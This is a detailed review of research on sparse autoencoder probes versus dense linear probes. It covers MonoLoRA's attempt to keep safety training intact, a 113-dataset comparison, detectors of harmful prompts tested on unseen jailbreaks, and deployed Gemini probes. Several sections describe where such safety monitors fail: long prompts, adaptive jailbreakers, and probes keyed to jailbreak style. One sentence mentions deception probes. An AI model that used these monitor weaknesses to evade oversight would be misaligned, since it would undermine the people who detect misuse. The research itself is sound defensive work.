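As a control, Olson and colleagues removed the sparsity penalty, and the SAE's accuracy went back to roughly that of the ordinary features, so a wider layer alone doesn't explain the differences. Another experiment weakens the case for sparse features. Skipping the SAE's nonlinear step when training the classifier improved accuracy for the SAEs with the heaviest sparsity penalties. Without that step, each feature is just a weighted sum of the encoder's original numbers, so a linear classifier trained on these features can't express any rule that it couldn't express using the original numbers. Heavy sparsity was evidently discarding useful information. Olson and colleagues also suspect that training the SAE on ImageNet first makes the classes easier to fit, which would help training rather than generalisation.

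### MonoLoRA

The single language-model experiment in *Beyond Interpretability* concerns a different problem. When someone fine-tunes a chat model on a harmless task, the model often loses some of its safety training. Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent this with MonoLoRA, a variant of LoRA. Ordinary LoRA changes the output of a layer to

y = W₀x + ABx

where x is the layer's input and W₀ is its original weight matrix. B squeezes the input down to a few numbers (eight in this experiment) and A expands them again. Only A and B change during training. MonoLoRA puts a ReLU, written σ, at every stage of the addition:

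y = W₀x + σ(A σ(B σ(x)))

Suppose x = (3, −1), B adds its two inputs together, and A multiplies the result by 2 for the first output and by −1 for the second. Under LoRA, Bx is 2 and the layer's output changes by (4, −2). Under MonoLoRA, the first ReLU turns x into (3, 0), so B gives 3 and A gives (6, −3), and the last ReLU changes this to (6, 0). A MonoLoRA update can therefore raise a layer's outputs but never lower them. Because the update isn't linear, engineers also can't merge it into W₀ after training, as they can with LoRA.

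An update with many zeros is meant to disturb less of what the model already knows. Zhang and colleagues use the share of zeros, about 37% to 46% in their tests, as a stand-in for monosemanticity. It is a weak stand-in, because the first ReLU removes the negative coordinates of an input from the residual stream, where no single coordinate has any particular reason to represent a concept. MonoLoRA has no dictionary and no nameable features, so the experiment tests sparse updates and provides no direct evidence about SAEs.

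They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 5,000 examples from each of two datasets. SST2 contains sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative, and Dolly contains general instructions with written answers. Two other models, ShieldGemma-9B and Beavertails-7B, then rated how unsafe the fine-tuned model's replies were on a separate set of safety prompts, so lower safety scores are better. The task score is accuracy for SST2 and overlap with a reference answer for Dolly.

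| Task and method | ShieldGemma | Beavertails | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, before fine-tuning | 4.83 | 20.9 | 88.65 |
| SST2, LoRA | 7.90 | 20.6 | 92.78 |
| SST2, MonoLoRA | 3.53 | 20.0 | 94.84 |
| Dolly, before fine-tuning | 4.83 | 20.9 | 10.21 |
| Dolly, LoRA | 6.12 | 23.8 | 14.08 |
| Dolly, MonoLoRA | 6.04 | 22.6 | 14.48 |

The two judges show a clear benefit from MonoLoRA on different datasets. With ShieldGemma as the judge, MonoLoRA more than halves the unsafe score on SST2 but makes almost no difference on Dolly (6.12 against 6.04). With Beavertails as the judge, ordinary LoRA did no damage on SST2, so there was nothing to prevent, but on Dolly LoRA raised the score by 2.9 points and MonoLoRA by only 1.7.

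The SST2 result may also reflect a habit of giving one-word replies. The model went through the 5,000 film-review examples twenty times, always learning to reply with one word, so it may answer a dangerous question with "negative", which is safe but useless. If MonoLoRA strengthened this habit, that could explain why the model scored as safer than it did before any fine-tuning. Counting the one-word replies would show whether this happened. A fairer baseline, such as LoRA with fewer passes through the data, would also help. The instructions that accompany the code for *Beyond Interpretability* cover the image experiments but not MonoLoRA, which makes the result harder for others to check.

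### What can carry over to language models

The experiments with frozen networks carry over most easily to language models, because a probe on a language model has the same design. If SAE features make a linear classifier less likely to fit wrong labels, they could well do the same for text. The non-negative features scored better, but using them would require training the language model with that constraint, so the SAE results are more relevant to existing models.

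Pixel noise has no close equivalent in text, because it changes every part of an image slightly, whereas a typo replaces whole tokens. Sketches are a better analogy, because they show the same content in a different form, as a translation or a change of writing style does. On sketches, the SAE gains were around one point or less, and the ResNet in the larger study lost more than three points.

Single features may also work better for classifying images than for classifying text. ImageNet labels are objects, so a feature that responds to boathouses comes close to identifying the boathouse class by itself. Whether a request to a chatbot is harmful depends on many things, including what the user wants and how they would use the response, and there may be no short list of features that covers them. A direct test would use labelled text and a language model's activations to compare sparse autoencoder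 features with a well-tuned dense probe. Kantamneni and colleagues ran this comparison on 113 datasets.

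## Comparison across 113 datasets: sparse-feature classifiers against ordinary ones

Each of the 113 datasets is built around a yes-or-no question about a piece of text between 5 and 1,024 tokens long. Some questions are easy for a language model, such as whether a passage contains the phrase "living room" or whether a named athlete plays basketball. Others are hard, such as whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. Kantamneni and colleagues found no average advantage for sparse probes over dense ones in any of the conditions they tried. They had expected sparse probes to do slightly worse when training data were plentiful and clean, because an SAE loses some information, but had hoped for an advantage in harder conditions, where a dense probe might learn the wrong rule.

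### How they built the probes

The main experiments use Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for it. The researchers ran each text through the model and kept the residual-stream vector of the last token at layer 20. The model has processed the whole text by the last token, so this vector can contain the answer. They picked layer 20 because the baselines did best there.

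For a sparse probe, they passed the same vector through the SAE and calculated a gap for each feature i:

dᵢ = |average zᵢ over training texts labelled 1 − average zᵢ over training texts labelled 0|

Here zᵢ is the feature's activation strength. They kept the k features with the largest gaps and combined them using logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which can set unhelpful weights to zero.

This rule is quick to compute, but it doesn't account for how much a feature varies within each class. Suppose feature A has strength 2 on every positive text and 0 on every negative one, while feature B has strength 50 on 10% of the positive texts and 4% of the negative ones, and 0 on the rest. Feature A separates the classes perfectly and has a gap of 2. Feature B is nearly useless by itself, but its average strengths are 5 and 2, so its gap is 3 and it ranks higher. With k = 128 there is probably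 room for both, but a very small k might leave out A.

In a preliminary search over the Gemma Scope SAEs, dictionary size hardly affected probe quality, but probes were better with a larger k and with SAEs that had more active features (a higher L0). The researchers therefore took the SAE with the highest L0 at each of three sizes (about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million features) and used k = 16 and k = 128 with each, giving six sparse probes. They acknowledge that the search used test scores, which gives the SAEs a small advantage.

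Five baselines worked directly on the activation vector:

- Logistic regression, with an L2 penalty on large weights. This is the ordinary dense probe.
- PCA regression, which first reduces the vector to at most 100 directions along which the data vary most.
- K-nearest neighbours, which looks up the labels of the most similar training examples.
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees.
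- A small neural network with one to three hidden layers.

Each baseline was tuned over ten settings, such as ten strengths of the L2 penalty. Logistic regression was most often the best of the five baselines.

### The quiver of arrows

With 113 tasks and eleven probes, some sparse probes will beat the baselines by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues guarded against this with a test they call the "quiver of arrows", where each arrow is a method available to someone building a classifier. For each task, they chose the baseline with the highest AUROC on validation data held out from the training examples, and recorded its AUROC on the test data. They then added the sparse probes to the candidates and repeated the procedure. The difference between the two test scores measures the gain from having SAEs available.

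An invented example shows why the choice must be made before the test. Suppose a dense and a sparse probe are equally good overall, and their scores on four tasks vary only by chance.

| Task | Dense, validation | Sparse, validation | Dense, test | Sparse, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| D | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

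Each probe averages 0.81 on the test data. If we take the higher test score for each task, we get 0.84, 0.84, 0.82 and 0.82, an average of 0.83, which makes the sparse probe appear to add 0.02 and win on half the tasks. Nobody could achieve that gain, because it requires knowing the test results in advance. If we choose by validation score instead, we use the sparse probe on A and B and the dense one on C and D, and the average is again 0.81. A second dense probe whose scores differed by chance would have shown the same apparent gain.

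Under the quiver test, adding a method can also worsen the results, because a sparse probe may do well on the validation data by luck and be chosen over a better baseline. With six sparse probes, there are six chances for this to happen. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that this may disadvantage SAEs, but when they compared the best sparse probe directly with the best baseline, the sparse probe still did worse on average.

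### Plenty of clean data

In standard conditions, with up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the procedure picked a sparse probe on 14 of the 113 tasks. The average test score fell slightly, and the loss came from those 14 choices, since nothing changed on the other 99 tasks.

The paper's appendix gives a more detailed picture for 46 of the tasks, with separate scores for logistic regression and for a sparse probe with k = 128 and an L0 of 408. Logistic regression averaged 0.934 and the sparse probe 0.919 (own arithmetic). These are some of the individual results:

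| Question | Logistic regression | Sparse probe |
|---|---|---|
| Is this commonsense statement true? | 0.695 | 0.708 |
| Does the text contain "living room"? | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Is this historical figure a politician? | 0.750 | 0.746 |
| Does this athlete play basketball? | 0.995 | 0.988 |
| Is this headline about Iran? | 0.991 | 0.947 |
| Is this post hate speech? | 0.722 | 0.674 |
| Do these two sentences mean the same? | 0.891 | 0.823 |

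The sparse probe won on only one of the 46 tasks, the commonsense task, and by a small margin. This count is slightly unfair to SAEs, because logistic regression scored at least 0.998 on 17 of the tasks, which left almost no room for improvement. Still, the sparse probe won on only one of the other 29.

Sparse probes did about as well as ordinary classifiers when a single feature matched the concept being classified. One feature for living rooms scored 0.999 alone. For basketball players, the best single feature scored 0.943, a sparse probe with 128 features scored 0.988, and logistic regression scored 0.995. On nearly all the datasets, the score kept rising as the researchers allowed more features, which suggests that the SAE spreads most of these concepts over many features.

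Newer SAE designs haven't made sparse probes much better. This finding rests on a comparison of eight designs, from the original ReLU version of October 2023 to the Matryoshka SAE of December 2024, on a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B. Newer designs tended to score slightly higher on probing, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Few examples and unequal classes

The scarce-data tests used 20 training-set sizes, from 2 to 1,024 examples. They are the most direct test of the argument that a classifier with fewer weights is less able to fit chance patterns in its training data.

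Adding sparse probes gave no meaningful average gain at any training-set size, even though the selection procedure often picked them when there were very few examples. With so few examples, most methods get a perfect validation score, and Kantamneni and colleagues broke ties in favour of the sparse probes. At the smallest sizes, the experiment therefore compares defaulting to sparse probes with defaulting to baselines, and defaulting to sparse probes was no better.

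The L2 penalty probably explains much of this, because it restricts the dense probe too. A sparse probe also has to find its features from the same few examples. With four texts, two in each class, hundreds of irrelevant features could easily differ more between the classes than the relevant one does.

To test the effect of class imbalance, the researchers varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95% and kept the same share in the test data. The procedure picked sparse probes more often when the imbalance was extreme, but sparse probes again brought no average gain.

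The replication on Llama-3.1-8B had the same overall result for scarce data, class imbalance and wrong labels. In standard conditions, sparse probes did much better than ordinary ones on a few Llama tasks, which hadn't happened with Gemma, but not on average. The replication used one SAE with 128,000 features and an L0 of 55. Since a higher L0 made better probes on Gemma, an SAE with a higher L0 might have done better on Llama too.

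### Wrong labels

The quiver test doesn't suit the label-noise experiments, because the validation examples come from the training data and have wrong labels too.

The damage is easy to calculate. When the classes are balanced and a share η of the labels is flipped at random, a probe's AUROC on the noisy labels is on average

0.5 + (1 − 2η)(A − 0.5)

where A is its AUROC on clean labels. At η = 0.3, two probes with true scores of 0.90 and 0.92 would score 0.660 and 0.668. The better probe still comes out ahead on average, but the gap has shrunk from 0.02 to 0.008. With about 200 validation examples, chance alone moves each score by around 0.04 (own arithmetic), so the validation data say very little about which probe to use.

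Kantamneni and colleagues reasoned that it would then be sensible to use the method that had worked best in other settings, so they compared logistic regression with one sparse probe, using the 16,000-feature SAE and k = 128. The sparse probe did better on quite a few individual combinations of dataset and noise level, but not on average at any noise level. A partial exception came from a grammar dataset with real labelling errors instead of random flips, where a single feature classified the mislabelled sentences more accurately than logistic regression did.

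### Why the image result looked better

In the image experiments in *Beyond Interpretability*, SAE features had performed much better than ordinary ones at the highest noise levels. The two studies differ in several ways, and neither shows which difference matters, but the most likely explanation seems to be how they treated the baseline. The text study tried ten L2 penalty strengths to keep its dense probe from fitting the wrong labels, whereas the image study didn't compare its SAE with an ordinary classifier that had similar protection.

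The classifiers also differed in which features they used. The image classifier used all 2,048 SAE features, while the text probe used 128 of 16,000, chosen by comparing class averages. Wrong labels make that choice less reliable, because flipping a share η of the labels multiplies the expected gap between a feature's class averages by 1 − 2η. At 40% noise, a gap of one standard deviation would shrink to an expected 0.2 standard deviations. With 512 examples per class, about 128 of 16,000 irrelevant features would show a gap of 0.17 standard deviations or more by chance, if all features varied equally (own arithmetic). The useful feature would probably still be selected, but so would many irrelevant ones, which the probe could then use to fit the wrong labels.

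Pretraining may also have helped the image SAE, because its features came from the same kind of photographs that the classifier then had to sort. With 2,048 features for such a narrow collection, its dictionary might well match the classes. The Gemma Scope SAEs have to cover all kinds of text and were not trained specifically for front pages or hate speech.

Finally, the image task had 100 classes and the text tasks had two. A linear classifier needs a separate set of weights for each class, so the image classifier had about 200,000 weights with which to overfit. The image study also measured accuracy, while the text study used AUROC. Rerunning the image experiment with a tuned penalty would be a simple way to narrow down the causes. If that removed the SAE's lead, it would also remove most of the disagreement between the studies.

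### Unfamiliar inputs

The covariate-shift tests are closest to the usual meaning of out-of-distribution generalisation. The researchers trained probes on eight tasks in standard conditions, then tested each on 300 examples of a different kind from the training data.

| Training question | Shifted test data |
|---|---|
| Is this historical figure male? American? A politician? (three tasks) | Names with altered spelling or form, or cartoon characters |
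| Does the text contain "living room"? "Social security"? "Control group"? (three tasks) | Text in another language |
| Is this sentence grammatical? | A more extreme version from GLUE-X, a benchmark of shifted language tasks |
| Does this sentence answer the question? | A more extreme version from GLUE-X |

Here the validation labels are correct, but the validation texts come from the training distribution. A probe that detects "living room" perfectly in English gets a perfect validation score whether or not it works in French. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore compared logistic regression with a single sparse probe again. Logistic regression generalised better overall, and the sparse probes did particularly poorly on the politician, living-room and question-answering tasks.

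In the living-room task, the feature with the closest description had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on the French test set. When the researchers had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. The other features did not make up for this. Of the eight with the largest gaps between the classes, none scored above 0.65 on the French texts, and three scored below 0.5, which is worse than guessing.

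The feature described as "mentions of living rooms" covers something much closer to the English phrase than to the concept in any language. Its meaning is clear enough, but it is too narrow for the new data. A dense probe isn't restricted to the SAE's dictionary, so it can use directions that the two languages share, if the model has any. Kantamneni and colleagues also considered whether the sparse probes had relied on irrelevant features, but removing those features recovered only a small part of the lost performance.

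The evidence from these tests is weaker than one might expect from 113 datasets, because only eight datasets are shifted and three of those involve the same change, a new language. With 300 test examples, chance can move an AUROC of 0.8 by about 0.025 (own arithmetic), so small differences on one dataset mean little. The researchers also chose a 131,000-feature SAE with an L0 of 114 because its features already had descriptions, although they used a higher-L0 SAE of the same size elsewhere. That choice probably lowered the sparse probes' scores, but it wouldn't explain a fall from 0.99 to 0.64.

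### How the authors came to a negative result

The researchers had hoped for the opposite outcome, and a post they published a few months before the paper was more optimistic. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how they were misled several times by promising SAE results, only for the advantage to shrink or vanish once they built a stronger baseline. This happened with probes that read every token and with searches for faulty datasets.

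The early wins on very noisy datasets came from taking the higher of the test scores, as in the invented example above. When the researchers chose by validation score instead, they couldn't reliably tell whether the sparse probe or the baseline would do better on a given dataset, and they concluded that the early wins were probably due to chance. Sparse probes may still be better on some of those datasets, but that is little use without a way to tell which ones.

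A reader of the post objected that even a perfect SAE might do badly in this evaluation. All the tasks use the same layer, and a model may represent some concepts clearly only at another one. Some concepts may also combine more simple features than a sparse probe can include. In both cases, a dense probe can still classify examples by combining many weakly related directions. The reader proposed that the quiver include every method at several layers. A reply agreed that using a single layer somewhat favours ordinary probes, but doubted that changing this would make a big difference.

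This objection affects what we can conclude from the results about SAEs as a way of understanding models. An SAE could capture the model's own concepts faithfully and its features could still make poor classifiers, because the model's concepts needn't match the categories that people want to detect. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly concede that even the model's true features might offer only a mild advantage. They suggest testing this on models trained on board games, whose true features are known. For someone who wants a more robust classifier, though, the objection explains why dense probes perform better but gives no reason to switch to SAE features.

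*sae probes*, a Python package built around the paper's tasks, makes the comparison easier to repeat. It generates the activations and runs the benchmark on other models, including Gemma-2-2B. Smith and colleagues ran a related out-of-distribution test that looks in much more depth at one practical problem, detecting harmful requests. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both studies, so the second isn't a fully independent check on the first.

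## Detecting harmful requests: a test with unfamiliar jailbreaks

Smith and colleagues wanted to test SAEs on a task that matters to people with no interest in interpretability. They chose to detect harmful intent in users' prompts to a chat model, and to test the detector on jailbreaks that were not in its training data.

The dense probe was almost perfect on unfamiliar prompts, while the sparse probes got worse. The researchers had expected the sparse probes to generalise better. They assumed that harmful intent is a fairly simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger, violence and the phrasing typical of jailbreaks, and that an SAE would have a feature or a small group of features for each. A sparse probe would then have less room than a dense one to fit spurious patterns.

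### How they made the test unfamiliar

The test used Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of the model in Kantamneni and colleagues' main experiments, and the probes again used activations from layer 20. The dataset had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples of the same kind, and 3,850 OOD examples that differed from these in three ways.

| | Training and validation | OOD test |
|---|---|---|
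| Source of the prompts | HarmBench (harmful requests) and Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | AdvBench (harmful requests), prompts that models often refuse by mistake, and an internal chat dataset |
| Jailbreaks | Three role-play prompts and one string of tokens found by a search program | Two other prompts |
| Harmless rewrites | Count the words in the text; ignore one instruction in a list | Repeat the text in capitals; list synonyms for its key words |

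Where they had jailbreaks of different strengths, the researchers put the weaker ones in the training set to make the OOD test harder.

The harmless rewrites keep the text of a prompt but change what the user wants done with it. For example, a user might ask how many words a request for burglary advice contains, which the model can answer without helping with a burglary. A probe that detects only criminal vocabulary, or the writing style of harmful requests in benchmarks, would wrongly flag such prompts as harmful.

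The test has no similar safeguard for the jailbreaks. The researchers added them only to harmful prompts, so a probe could score well by recognising the style of a jailbreak instead of the harm in the request. Wrapping some harmless requests in the same jailbreaks would show how much the probes rely on that style.

### The dense probe makes almost no mistakes

The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and just over 0.999 on the OOD set. This surprised the researchers, who had thought harmful intent was complicated to detect.

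Single SAE features did much worse and couldn't even fit the training set, although in some cases the best one came close to the dense probe on the OOD set. Probes with several features fit the training data and were nearly perfect on new examples of the same kind. Smith and colleagues report that this took about 20 features, but that five were enough to close most of the gap to the dense probe. With either number, the sparse probes transferred less well to the OOD set than the dense probe.

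They tried several changes to improve the sparse probes. Selecting features jointly with an L1-penalised regression gave similar results to Kantamneni and colleagues' ranking by class averages. Taking each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt worked slightly better than using only its activation at the marker that closes the user's turn. Researchers at Anthropic had found a clearer benefit from using the highest activation in a classifier for dangerous biology questions, but here the model seems to collect information about the request at the closing marker.

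The SAE's training data mattered more. The public Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model were trained on its activations on ordinary web-style text, formatted to look like user prompts, and not on the model's own conversations. They might therefore have lacked features that matter only in chat. Further training on real chat data closed about half the gap between the sparse and dense probes, and training a new SAE from scratch on chat data worked about equally well. Resetting some of the features before the extra training made no clear difference, and neither did including the probing task's harmful and harmless prompts in the training data.

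This experiment could hardly have shown an advantage for SAEs, because the dense probe's AUROC was above 0.999 and a perfect sparse probe would have gained less than 0.001. The results refute the prediction that a dense probe would learn spurious patterns on this task and fail when they changed, but they can't show whether SAE features would help on a task where dense probes do fail. An AUROC of 0.999 also doesn't show that a cut-off chosen on the training data would still work on the new prompts.

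### What the reconstruction loses

A sparse probe might do worse because it can use only a few features, or because the SAE has discarded useful information. To test the second possibility, Smith and colleagues trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. This probe has as many weights as the ordinary dense probe and can draw on every active feature. The table shows how much lower this probe's AUROC was than that of a probe trained on the original activations.

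| SAE | Training data | New data of the same kind | OOD data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After fine-tuning on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

In 1,000 pairs, each with one harmful and one harmless OOD prompt, the ordinary dense probe ranks about one pair in the wrong order, while the probe on the original SAE's reconstructions misranks about 49 (own arithmetic). On familiar data, using the SAE adds only about two misranked pairs per 1,000.

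If x is the original activation, x̂ the reconstruction and e the reconstruction error, then x = x̂ + e, and a dense probe with weights w computes

w · x = w · x̂ + w · e

The last term is the part of the probe's score that the SAE discards. Judging by the table, it appears to matter little on familiar prompts but a good deal on unfamiliar ones.

This can happen when more than one rule gives the right answers on the training data. Suppose the SAE blurs the model's representation of what the user wants, but preserves criminal vocabulary and requests to count words. A probe could then learn to flag criminal vocabulary unless the user asks for a word count. That rule works on the training set's word-counting prompts but fails on the OOD set, where the user asks for synonyms. Anyone who checked the SAE only on familiar data would conclude that it had kept everything relevant.

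Alternatively, the reconstruction may still contain the information, but the probe trained on it learns a worse rule that fits the training data equally well. Training a new probe on reconstructions of some OOD prompts and testing it on the rest would help distinguish the two explanations. If the new probe reached 0.999, the information survived, but the original probe didn't learn to use it from its training set. If it stayed near 0.95, the SAE had discarded the information.

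Fine-tuning on chat data reduced the OOD loss by only about a fifth, from 0.048 to 0.039, but closed about half the gap for sparse probes. So it may have done more to gather the relevant concept into fewer features than to recover what the SAE had left out.

### Why the sparse probes transferred badly

With enough data, a probe can ignore patterns that occur by chance in its training examples, and both kinds of probe did so here. The difference on the OOD set must therefore come from how much each kind relied on patterns that held only in the original datasets. Smith and colleagues offer four explanations for why the sparse probes relied more on such patterns, and guess that several apply at once.

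Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts, in which case a sparse probe would perform poorly even if the SAE's features matched the model's own concepts exactly. The category is certainly fuzzy, since it depends on the values of whoever labels the prompts, but this explanation doesn't fit well with how well a dense probe generalises. The probe on the reconstructions also lost accuracy even though it could use every feature, which suggests that the SAE discards useful information and that the complexity of harmful intent is not the only cause. Raising k far beyond 50, the largest value tested, would show how much of the remaining gap comes from limiting the number of features.

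The SAE may also have learned the right concepts imprecisely. A feature for dangerous requests might miss some of them and respond to harmless ones that look similar. Single features improved after fine-tuning on chat data, which fits this explanation. Someone could test it by labelling a varied set of prompts by hand and measuring how often the best features fail to activate on prompts that match their descriptions.

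The dictionary may lack some of the directions the probe needs, so the probe has to approximate them with the features it has. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the same team published in late 2025, notes that larger SAEs capture concepts that smaller ones leave in the reconstruction error. If missing directions cause the OOD loss, the loss should therefore shrink as the dictionary grows. Adding the task's own prompts to the SAE's training data didn't help, which is slight evidence against this explanation, but the researchers warn that their setup may be too noisy to reveal small improvements.

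Finally, SAE features may represent spurious patterns as cleanly as the real concept, and limiting a probe to 20 features does not favour either. A person could remove the irrelevant features and retest the probe, though this helped Kantamneni and colleagues' probes only a little. The jailbreak study had fewer left to remove, because the researchers had already used SAE features to find and correct several accidental differences between the datasets. Those corrections also helped the dense probe.

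If the SAE's features are noisy or miss some concepts, better training could help. But if harmful intent is a mixture of hundreds of concepts, no improvement to the SAE will let a handful of its features detect it reliably.

A reader of Smith and colleagues' post suggested instead that the SAE may have faithfully captured the model's own notion of harm, and that this notion differs slightly from the benchmark's. The reader proposed using SAE features to predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request after reading part of it. If the features predicted behaviour well but the benchmark labels poorly, that would mean the SAE had found the model's concept of harm.

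### Does a sparse probe test interpretability?

Marks disagreed that the experiment reveals a weakness in SAEs. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few reasonable concepts. That idea isn't specific to SAEs, or even to neural networks, and it could be false even if SAEs worked perfectly. He was glad the team ran the experiment, but thought it showed a limitation of interpretability more generally.

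Marks also pointed out that nobody used the meaning of the features in these probes. An algorithm chose them, and it would have chosen the same ones if they had no descriptions. He would accept a test in which a person reads the descriptions and decides which features the classifier may use, since human understanding would then affect the result.

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that if SAEs are to be justified on practical grounds, they should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been happy with a sparse probe that came close to the dense one. He took the large gap between the two as a sign that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts, "whether because harmful intent isn't a true concept, or because our SAEs suck". He added that his team disagreed about how much weight to give this one experiment.

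Marks's argument is convincing for the sparse probes, because a clean feature can still be the wrong one to rely on. But it doesn't cover the probes trained on reconstructions. Those probes had no sparsity limit and lost accuracy because they worked from the SAE's version of the activations, so their drop in accuracy is better evidence about SAEs in particular. Marks agreed that poor reconstruction is a reason to think less of SAEs if one had expected them to do better.

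### The decision to do less SAE research

The jailbreak test alone would not have changed the team's plans. Smith and colleagues also cite the results of Kantamneni and colleagues, and studies in which SAEs did poorly at steering models or removing knowledge from them. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, had also tried using SAE probes to detect deceptive behaviour and found that ordinary linear probes did better. This supports the jailbreak result because it comes from another organisation and concerns a different concept. SAEs' successes against a fair baseline were mostly on narrow or artificial tasks, such as recognising regular expressions, which are patterns used to search text.

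The team therefore decided in 2025 to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They still expected SAEs to be helpful for exploring unexplained behaviour in models. They recommended that anyone continuing to work on SAEs spend less effort on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and more on finding out why SAEs fail at practical tasks.

Their view had changed little by the end of the year. Google DeepMind's retrospective says the prediction that sparse SAE probes would generalise better "by and large seems to have been false", with a partial exception for detecting personal information. It generally recommends using SAEs to discover things nobody thought to look for, and building a labelled dataset once it is clear what to detect. Nanda had already told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he was "a big convert to probes".

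The team still released a new set of SAEs in December 2025. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that the SAEs cover every layer of the Gemma 3 models, up to 27 billion parameters, and that basic SAE research remains a low priority. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) say they released the SAEs in response to a surge of work that uses SAEs to study how models carry out complex behaviour. They do not list improved robustness as a reason.

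Even so, the new SAEs would allow a better version of the jailbreak test. Each SAE trained on a base model has a counterpart fine-tuned for the chat model, as Smith and colleagues had recommended. The training method is also meant to reduce feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over cases that a more general one should cover. Some of the SAEs have up to a million features, so researchers could check whether the OOD loss shrinks as SAEs get larger.

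As of 2026, the strongest evidence on detecting harmful requests comes from probes that don't use SAEs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes directly on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini. The task is hard because harmful requests closely resemble ordinary security work, and the probes scored far below the perfect scores of the earlier study.

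Long prompts caused many of the errors, because a probe that averages its score over all the tokens can miss a harmful passage that takes up a small part of a long document. Kramár and colleagues improved on this with probes that use the highest-scoring token or short stretch of text instead of the average. They reduced errors further by sending a full language model the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain.

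The changes also did not significantly reduce the success of jailbreaks by attackers who adapt to the defence, a kind of attack the 2025 study did not include. None of Kramár and colleagues' designs uses SAE features, so their results don't show whether such features would help. But this test leaves room for improvement, unlike the earlier one, so it would be a better place to look for a benefit from SAEs.

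## Transfer across domains, languages and real user data

In several studies, SAE features have outperformed dense probes on unfamiliar data, in tasks ranging from spotting unanswerable questions to finding customers' addresses in chat messages. Most of these results depend on a weak comparison. Either the SAE classifier used the whole text while the dense probe used a single token, or the researchers could identify the best feature only by testing it on the new data. The result closest to everyday use comes from Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools. It compared its SAE probes with stronger alternatives, but on private data that outsiders can't check.

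### Questions that have no answer

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied answerability, which is whether a model has what it needs to answer a question. They chose this concept because it takes different forms in different settings. They trained probes on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of short passages with questions, half of which the passage doesn't answer. They then tested the probes on four other datasets.

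| Test data | An unanswerable example | Result at layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| IDK (short passages with questions) | Where an arrest took place, when the passage gives no location | A few SAE features did as well as the dense probe |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | A question paired with a passage about something similar | SAE features did badly |
| Equations | n × t, when only n and u have values | Several SAE features and the dense probe did well |
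| Celebrities | The age of a person with an invented name | A few SAE features did well and the dense probe did badly |

The model was the chat version of Gemma 2, with Gemma Scope SAEs of 131,000 features. Each SAE probe used one feature and learned only a scale and an offset. On new SQuAD questions, the best features had an accuracy of about 0.8, compared with about 0.9 for the dense probes. On the other datasets, according to the ICML 2025 abstract of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, the SAE features ranged from almost random to better than the dense probes. Both kinds of probe generally performed worse at layer 20.

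The main results use each feature's score before the JumpReLU threshold sets weak scores to zero. At that point, a feature is in effect a dense probe whose weights come from the SAE instead of from labelled examples. The feature's advantage on celebrities therefore can't come from sparsity, because a dense probe could have used the same direction, but training on the SQuAD examples didn't produce it. The SAE contributed 131,000 directions to try. After the threshold, fewer features were relevant, but some still transferred well.

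### Why the best feature is hard to use

Someone who has only SQuAD labels has to choose a feature by its SQuAD score. In an invented example, ten features all score about 0.8 on SQuAD. On the celebrity questions, nine score 0.50 and one scores 0.75, while a dense probe scores 0.60. A chart of all ten would show an SAE feature beating the dense probe by 15 points. But someone choosing among them without celebrity labels would get 0.525 on average, so the dense probe would be the better choice. Anyone with celebrity labels can use them to train a dense probe too.

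The good features are probably not flukes. Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately and found features with an accuracy above 0.8 for each one. On the 600 celebrity questions, the best of 131,000 useless features would reach only about 0.59 by luck (own arithmetic, treating the features as independent). But at layer 20, the good features for BoolQ, equations and celebrities were different from those found by searching SQuAD.

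A feature's rank on SQuAD partly predicted how well it transferred to other datasets. At layer 31, the top three SQuAD features also generalised better than the rest, but at other layers only the top feature did. Combining up to five features raised accuracy on SQuAD but did no better than the best single feature on other datasets.

Heindrich and colleagues suspect that the SAE splits a complex concept such as answerability into several narrower features. It's also possible that these datasets don't share a concept. A feature for famous actors would separate real celebrities from invented names, and a feature that detects a new letter would separate answerable equations from unanswerable ones, but neither would represent answerability.

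Dense probes were also unreliable here. Ten probes trained on different samples of SQuAD varied a lot in accuracy on the other datasets, even though their weights pointed in similar directions. Part of this variation may come from measuring accuracy, which can drop just because the scores shift relative to the classification threshold. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it would show whether this happened to the dense probes and to the SAE features that scored close to random.

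### Reading the whole prompt

The answerability probes, like most of the text probes so far, use only the last token. An SAE gives a set of feature strengths for each token, so a classifier that uses the whole prompt has to combine these sets, a step called pooling.

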